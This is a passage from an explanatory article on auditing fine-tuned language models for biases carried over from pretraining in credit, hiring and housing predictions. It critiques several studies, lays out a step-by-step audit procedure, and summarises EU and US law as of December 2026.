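| Logistic regression on a few demographic features | 0.19 |

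The language model did no better than a transformer that had never learned from ordinary text, so its prior gave it no visible advantage. The training data covered about 4 million people, and the best tree-based model improved very little after the first 100,000. With that many records, a model can learn most of what it could have inferred from the words about the average person.

The prior may still affect individual predictions when models score equally. Sivak and colleagues found that the five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, but the models could still disagree on many other cases.

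An outside auditor would have trouble checking this. Statistics Netherlands doesn't let researchers take predictions about individuals off its secure computers, so the auditor would have to change records and run the model there, and could publish only averages. Dutch law also forbids using predictions from these records to make decisions about people.

The long-term aim, according to Princeton AI Lab's *The Book of Life*, is to train foundation models on millions of such books. That would make the two sources harder to tell apart, because part of the model's prior would come from the registry.

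### A few hundred clients

Employers and charities have far fewer records. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) studied 471 clients of a charity that works with people living on the streets. The task was to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021: none, temporary (such as a hospital, shelter or transitional housing), or permanent supportive housing. The records include gender, race, age range, earlier housing and details from case notes, such as whether the client had refused services.

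One study compared a random forest with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Some tests included a language model's summary of a client's case notes. Others included a hint pointing to the most predictive feature, the best housing the client had reached before 2019.

They measured gaps by gender and race using a version of equality of opportunity extended to four outcomes. For each outcome, they calculated how often the model recognised it in each group and how far that rate was from the rate for all clients. The table gives the average and the largest of these differences.

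| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Llama, zero-shot | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned, with hint | 69.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries and hint | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves accuracy but widens the gaps, and that summaries narrow them again. They also found that the hint narrowed the gaps when the model had no summaries but widened them when it did.

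The sample is too small to support such detailed conclusions. The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. The data included about four men for every woman, so the test set would have contained around 14 women, spread over four outcomes. If four women reached a shelter, a different prediction for one of them would change the recognition rate for that group by 25 percentage points. The largest gap in the table, 0.470, could easily come from two or three predictions.

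Llama's zero-shot predictions were right only 23% of the time, slightly less often than random guesses among four outcomes would be, so the small zero-shot gap isn't evidence of an unbiased prior either.

The random forest is more informative because it learned nothing from text, yet its average gap was the same as that of the fine-tuned Llama without summaries. The records alone could therefore have produced a gap of that size, though Llama's gap may have had other causes. Lee and colleagues go further and judge that zero-shot prediction adds no textual bias to the biases of ordinary tabular prediction. When they removed gender, race and other protected attributes from the prompts, neither accuracy nor fairness changed consistently. But they didn't test masked words or change one attribute in individual records, so a prior could have affected predictions without changing the average gap.

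Summaries and hints also mix the two sources. A summary contains new facts about the client, but a language model chose which facts to include and how to word them, so its associations may have influenced the result. The hint came from a random forest trained on the charity's records. It raised the zero-shot accuracy of a smaller, 17-billion-parameter model from 33% to 62%, while the average gap rose from 0.028 to 0.042. With the hint, that model's answers no longer reflect only its prior, even though nobody had fine-tuned it.

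### An invented workforce

In *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a fictional staff file created by IBM. The file describes 1,470 employees, 237 of whom left, and its features include marital status, gender and job role. The researchers used 80% of the records for training and tested the model on the remaining 294. They report an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.82 for the best conventional model.

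These scores are supposed to be averages over leavers and stayers, weighted by the size of each group. That makes high scores easy to get, because most people stayed. A model that predicted nobody would leave would score about 0.77 and be right 84% of the time. None of the conventional models was right more than 83% of the time. The researchers had added artificial leavers to the training data until they equalled the stayers in number, which tends to make a model predict too many departures.

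GPT-3.5's scores are also inconsistent if they are weighted averages. Weighted recall equals accuracy, so a recall of 0.94 would mean the model made at most 19 mistakes. Its weighted precision would then have to be at least 0.93, but the table gives 0.91. The researchers may have averaged GPT-3.5's scores differently from the other models' scores, in which case its lead could be smaller or larger than it looks.

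It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 received the employees' categories as words or numbers. Ma, Zhao and colleagues describe turning every category into a number, so that "divorced" might become 0, but they don't print a completed prompt. If GPT-3.5 received numbers, the feature name "marital status" could have influenced its predictions, but the prompt wouldn't have shown which employees were divorced. If it received the original words, its associations with divorce could also have influenced them directly. The study has no test that would distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't report results by group.

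Such a test could show an auditor whether GPT-3.5's prior survived fine-tuning, but not whether that prior is right about real employees, because IBM invented the data, including any link between marriage and resignation.

### Learning about individuals instead of groups

A model's reaction to a word like "divorced" could come from its prior or from a pattern among divorced people in the records. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may also use such words to recognise particular people.

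Researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts on qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. Some prompts contained only the text, while others began with a description of the person, such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree", or with an ID number. The researchers trained the model 30 times on each kind of prompt, using different random seeds.

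When the test set contained new texts but the same people, descriptions improved the predictions. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding a description to an ID number made almost no difference. When the test set contained new people, descriptions hardly helped. If the model had learned how women or graduates tend to rate texts, it should have applied this to women and graduates it hadn't seen.

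Orlikowski and colleagues then compared people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set with people whose combination was common. Descriptions improved predictions mainly for people with unique combinations. Each of their descriptions identified one person, as an ID number would, so the model could learn that person's habits without learning anything about the group.

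Models trained on incomes or resignations can learn real group patterns that may be weak in ratings of texts. Age and education, for example, strongly predict what a person earns but may barely predict how that person rates an email. LifeSentence and LABOR-LLM were also tested on people who weren't in their training data, so recognising individuals can't explain their accuracy.

This risk is greater if a company's staff file has a row for every employee in every month. Splitting the rows at random would put the same people in the training and test sets. If the company has only one divorced woman engineer in her fifties, a fine-tuned model could learn from her earlier rows that she tends to stay. Changing "divorced" to "married" in her record might then raise her predicted chance of leaving only because the record no longer matches those rows. An auditor could mistake this for the effect of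 a prior about marriage or a pattern among the company's divorced employees.

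## What an audit has to test

Auditors developed most of their routine checks for models that learn everything from the training records. They examine those records for bias, delete protected columns, test the finished model in one form and ask for an explanation of its decisions. Each check can miss something when a model already associates the words in a record with the outcome.

### Clean records and deleted columns

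A fine-tuned language model may rate divorced employees as more likely to leave even if its training records show no such link, so auditors can't rule out such associations by examining the records. Examining them is still useful because it shows which groups have few records, and a prior is most likely to persist for those groups.

Deleting a protected column may not hide that attribute from a model, because other columns can stand in for it. A conventional model has to learn the substitution from the records and needs enough rows to do so, whereas a language model already links "wife" with women. A women's college in one employee's record could be enough to indicate her sex, even if no other employee went there. With the sex column removed from the Adult dataset, GPT-3.5's zero-shot predictions still had a large gap between women and men.

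Deleting the column can also make an audit harder. If the company keeps no copy, nobody can compare groups afterwards. It's better to keep the column in a separate file that the auditor can use but the model can't.

### Approval of one text format

A company can write the same record in many ways, and a result for one may not hold for another. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It used eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, plus two FinMA models that other researchers had fine-tuned for finance. The study didn't fine-tune any of the ten on the loans, and its prompts included either no solved examples or two to eight.

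The study covers seven formats, including these three:

| Format | Part of a record |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months} |
| GReaT | age is 32, sex is female, loan duration is 48 months |
| LIFT | A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months |

The LIFT version has no feature names for age and sex, so changing the format can also change how much a model learns from the names.

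No format was best for every model and dataset. On the Ghanaian loans, one version of Gemma did best with GReaT and one version of Llama did best with LIFT. On the German loans, the FinMA models did best with lists or short sentences. Solved examples raised performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, with most of the gain coming from the first two, but they didn't consistently narrow the gap between men and women.

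Azime and colleagues conclude that GReaT and LIFT improve accuracy but worsen fairness. The evidence about fairness is weak. They chart the gaps for each format but list numbers only for JSON. These are some of the zero-shot equality of opportunity gaps, where a positive number favours men:

| Predictions | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
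| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random guesses | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |

Random guesses can't systematically favour either sex, yet on two of the three datasets they produced a gap between the sexes about twice as large as the largest gap from any language model. Either the test sets are too small to measure such gaps, or there is an error in the calculation. The US test set had only about 123 applicants, most of them men. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the sizes of the US and Ghanaian datasets.) The German loan data is the German Credit dataset, whose sex column is miscoded. Llama's gaps of zero may only mean that it gave everyone the same answer, as the models often did.

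Another problem with the Ghanaian task is that the model had to predict whether a person was likely to repay, but the outcome label records whether the bank granted the loan. A model could therefore have an accurate prior about repayment and still score badly. One of the listed features is the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which would nearly reveal the label to a logistic regression trained on the records.

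The study gives auditors a reason to test several formats, but doesn't establish how much the format affects fairness. A more sensitive test would give a model records of the same people in two formats and count how many predictions change. A fine-tuned model's predictions may change without any retraining if someone changes the software that writes the records, for example if an update to a staff database renames "marital status" to "family situation". An auditor should therefore approve a model together with the exact wording of its records, and repeat the test if the wording changes.

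### Explanations from outside and from the model

SHAP is a common method for explaining individual predictions. It starts from typical feature values, puts in a person's real values one at a time in different orders, and averages how much each feature changes the prediction. These averages add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction. For instance, if the average predicted chance of repayment is 80% and one borrower's is 70%, SHAP might attribute −7 points to the borrower's credit grade, −5 to debts and +2 to income.

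AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied SHAP to zero-shot predictions from three small language models and to LightGBM, a conventional model made of many decision trees. The data were about 396,000 loans from the US platform LendingClub. LightGBM ranked borrowers best, with an AUC of 0.73, against 0.67 for Gemma 2, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5. The table gives the average size of some features' contributions, in percentage points:

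| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Grade (A to G) | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Length of loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

LightGBM relied on the sub-grade, which contains the grade. The language models relied more on the plain grade, perhaps because letters like "A" and "F" appear as marks in text far more often than codes like "B4". They also made little use of the length of the loan, which was informative for LightGBM.

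A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. The language models' direction matches common sense, since riskier borrowers pay higher rates. But the lender sets the rate largely by sub-grade, so the two features move together, and LightGBM could split their joint effect in odd ways, as happened with "male" and "husband" in the regressions on income. Such a reversal gives an auditor reason to look for a prior, but it doesn't show that either model is wrong.

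AlMarri and colleagues also asked each language model whether a feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against a borrower. According to SHAP, however, high ratios counted in the borrower's favor in Gemma's predictions. But the question was about the feature in general, not how Gemma had used it, so the answer may have accurately reflected a general association that Gemma's predictions did not follow.

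Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked three commercial language models to explain the decisions of a conventional credit model, also on LendingClub data. When the prompt included the correct ranking of features, the language models copied it almost perfectly, with one wrong feature name in 3,000 answers. Without the ranking or any solved examples, the four features they chose as most important overlapped with the correct four by 6% to 23% on average, compared with 17% for picking four of the 24 features at random. A lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them therefore can't rely on a language model to work out the reasons.

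SHAP lists the columns that move a model's predictions, and an auditor needs access only to those predictions to use it. But it needs many of them. AlMarri and colleagues used about 440 predictions per loan, or 110,000 for a sample of 250 loans. SHAP also creates impossible records, such as a loan with grade A and sub-grade G5, so some of the measured contribution may be the model's reaction to the contradiction. After fine-tuning, SHAP can't separate the effect of the model's prior from that of the training records. The model's own explanations are useful mainly as suggestions about which associations to test. Neither study had a column for sex or race.

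### An audit in order

The steps below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cost estimates assume a company with 2,000 employee records that holds out 400 for testing and wants to audit a model that predicts which employees will leave.

| Step | Access needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional baseline | Training records | Minutes on an ordinary computer |
| Renamed records | Predictions only | 400 predictions per wording |
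| Masked records | Right to retrain | 5 training runs |
| Probes on realistic records | Predictions only | 800 predictions per attribute |
| Results by group size | Predictions and the number of training records per group | No extra runs |
| Repeated training | Right to retrain | 5 runs with real words, 10 with one attribute shuffled |
| Data the model can't have memorised | Predictions and new records | Little for probes; months if outcomes are needed |

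For the baseline, the auditor trains a logistic regression and a tree-based model on the same rows and measures how they react to an attribute such as divorce. If the original pretrained model is available, the auditor also measures its reaction before fine-tuning. These two results often indicate where the fine-tuned model's reaction came from:

| Effect of "divorced" before fine-tuning | In the conventional models | In the fine-tuned model | Likely source |
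|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk | None | Raises the risk | Prior |
| None | Raises the risk | Raises the risk | Training records |
| Raises the risk | Raises the risk | Raises the risk | Unclear without retraining |
| Raises the risk | None | None | Fine-tuning has removed the effect |

These are only indications, because conventional models can miss a real pattern in a small group, and zero-shot answers can change with the wording of the question.

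The next step is to change the wording of the records while keeping the facts the same. The auditor replaces "marital status" with "civil status", say, or turns a list into sentences, and counts how many predictions switch. Many switches show that the wording matters, but they could come from unfamiliar phrasing as well as from associations about people. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on masked records, which use neutral codes instead of the real words, gives stronger evidence. If divorce affects this copy's predictions less than those of a copy fine-tuned on the real words, the difference suggests that the prior is responsible, provided that the masked copy has learned what the records contain. Masking only the test records would save money, but the model has never seen records in that form, so a drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar codes.

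Probes then measure how the model treats individuals. The auditor changes "married" to "divorced", along with any words that would contradict it, such as "husband", and records how much the prediction changes. A larger change than in the conventional baseline suggests that the prior is influencing the prediction. If the average change is zero, the word has no average effect on how the model treats divorced people, though it may still raise some people's predictions and lower others'.

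Probes are especially valuable for small groups. Suppose the model gives 25 divorced employees a 25% chance of leaving and the true figure is 15%. If the auditor checks the prediction against what these employees did, the standard error of their observed leaving rate is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 25) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The prediction is wrong by 10 points, which is too close to that margin to detect reliably. A probe doesn't need outcomes, so the auditor can make the change in the records of several hundred married employees and measure the average reaction quite precisely. It then takes the baseline, or retraining, to judge whether the reaction is justified.

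The auditor should order the results by the number of training records in each group, including groups that combine attributes, such as divorced women. A prior would typically produce a reaction that is stronger in groups with fewer records and has the same direction as before fine-tuning. Chance patterns are also stronger in small groups, but their direction should vary from group to group.

Retraining with several random seeds shows whether a result is stable. The shuffled runs, in which one attribute has no real link to the outcome, give the most direct evidence that a prior remains after fine-tuning. An auditor with a larger budget could also fine-tune a different pretrained model on the same records. If one model's predictions change with divorce status in every run and the other's never do, the records alone can't explain the difference, although the models' architectures could.

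The last step checks for memorisation by repeating the test on private records or on records created after the model's release. A vendor might support its claims with results on public datasets such as Adult or German Credit, but the model may have already seen those rows along with their answers. AlMarri and colleagues argue that their prompt format made this unlikely for LendingClub loans, but a model might recognise a row's values in any layout. If the correct names help on a public dataset but not on the company's private records, one possible reason is that the model remembers the public rows. If they also help on private or newer records, that suggests a general association. The company can't measure accuracy on new employees until it sees who leaves, but it can start running probes immediately.

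An auditor who sees only predictions can show that a model treats divorced employees differently. With the training records, the auditor can also show that a conventional model doesn't. Attributing the difference to the prior with any confidence requires retraining. A model for 2,000 records is quick to fine-tune, but companies can be slow to arrange the retraining. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) warns that retraining a credit-scoring model takes months. Copies made only for testing may not need the whole approval process, because they never go into use.

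### Is masking a good remedy?

If masking words helps to find a prior, a company might consider using the masked model permanently. Whether that is wise depends on how many records the company has. The experiments on T0 showed that masking reduces performance most when data are scarce, which is also when a prior has the most influence.

The case for masking is strongest when a small group appears in a large dataset. If a company has 50,000 employee records, 25 of them from widowed people, replacing the marital status entries with codes would probably reduce the model's accuracy very little. The model wouldn't associate the code with widowhood, so its predictions for those 25 people would depend on their other features and any pattern in the records. It could still learn a chance pattern from those 25 records, particularly after many passes over the data.

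Masking every column is harder to justify. Llama 2, for example, predicted people's next jobs much worse when codes replaced job titles. A company could instead mask only the protected attributes and the words that reveal them, leaving education and job titles readable. Some revealing words can be replaced with neutral ones instead of codes, such as "spouse" for "husband" and "wife". Someone still has to find every revealing word, which may be impossible in case notes or free-text fields.

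Masking also does not remove bias from the records. If a bank used to refuse creditworthy women, a model trained on its records can learn to do the same even when the column for sex contains only "value_1" and "value_2". A coded column for marital status still contains marital status, so a lender that is not allowed to use this information has to remove the column.

A simpler remedy is to use a conventional model. Azime and colleagues recommend that lenders keep a validated conventional model as a baseline and use a language model's output only as decision support until it is both more accurate and fairer than the baseline. If feature names have to be masked so thoroughly that the language model no longer beats LightGBM, there is little reason to use the language model.

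### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software for recruiting and managing workers among the high-risk uses under the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The requirements for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and most are still missing.

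The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the Act's main provision on bias, as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those they find. This requirement suits a conventional model, but for a fine-tuned one it is unclear whether "training data" includes the text another company used for pretraining, which a bank could seldom examine anyway. Providers must also identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance, and an auditor should look for a prior where there is such a gap, as when the data includes only 25 divorced employees.

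Other parts of the Act are broader. Article 9 requires providers to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and doesn't limit this to risks that come from their own data. A model that underrates women because of an association learned in pretraining poses such a risk. Providers' technical documentation must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts. So the Act can apply to inherited bias, although it doesn't mention such bias or require the tests that would identify it.

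The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, affects audits in two ways. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access it needs to comply, even if the supplier offers a general-purpose model under an open licence. The regulation also allows companies to process sensitive data, which include ethnicity but not sex or marital status, to detect and correct bias if other data won't do. Companies must keep these data from other parties and delete them once the bias is corrected, which could make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor or repeat a test later.

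A company that fine-tunes a model doesn't have to document how someone else pretrained it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises guidelines under which a company takes on the duties of a model provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on a staff file would never use that much. A company that did exceed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The company can still be the provider of the high-risk system it builds.

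From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems, including banks that score individuals' credit, will also have to assess the effects on people's rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right, without averaging across rights. The method has no numeric scores, so it would complement the measurements above rather than replace them.

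New York City already requires audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers may use automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

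If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio depends only on results, so it includes any effect of a prior but can't be used to identify one. A prior that offsets a real difference would bring the ratio closer to 1. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and a prior is most likely to persist in groups of that size. The audit doesn't cover marital status. The law doesn't cover a tool that only predicts resignations unless the employer uses it to hire or promote.

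US credit law is stricter about what a model may use. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bar lenders from considering sex, race or marital status when evaluating applicants, so a serialized record shouldn't contain them. The ban applies whether a model's response to "divorced" came from loan records or from the internet. Lenders must also give the specific reasons for a refusal. Outside mortgages, they generally may not ask for an applicant's sex or race, so an auditor may have to estimate group membership or rely on probes.

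Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't cover marital status, though some state laws do. An employer that puts "female" into a record and acts on a prediction that changes with that word is in a weak legal position, regardless of where the model learned the association. If the record contains only indirect clues to a protected trait, a claimant may have to rely on disparate impact, the rule against practices that disadvantage a group without sufficient justification. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its credit rules. Private claimants can still use the rule in employment cases because it is part of Title VII itself.

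None of these laws requires a company to find out whether a bias came from pretraining. The source matters most when the company has to fix the bias, because correcting the training records won't remove an association that was never in them. To be able to find out, a company that buys a fine-tuned model can include in the contract a right to retrain the model or to have the vendor run the masked and shuffled versions.
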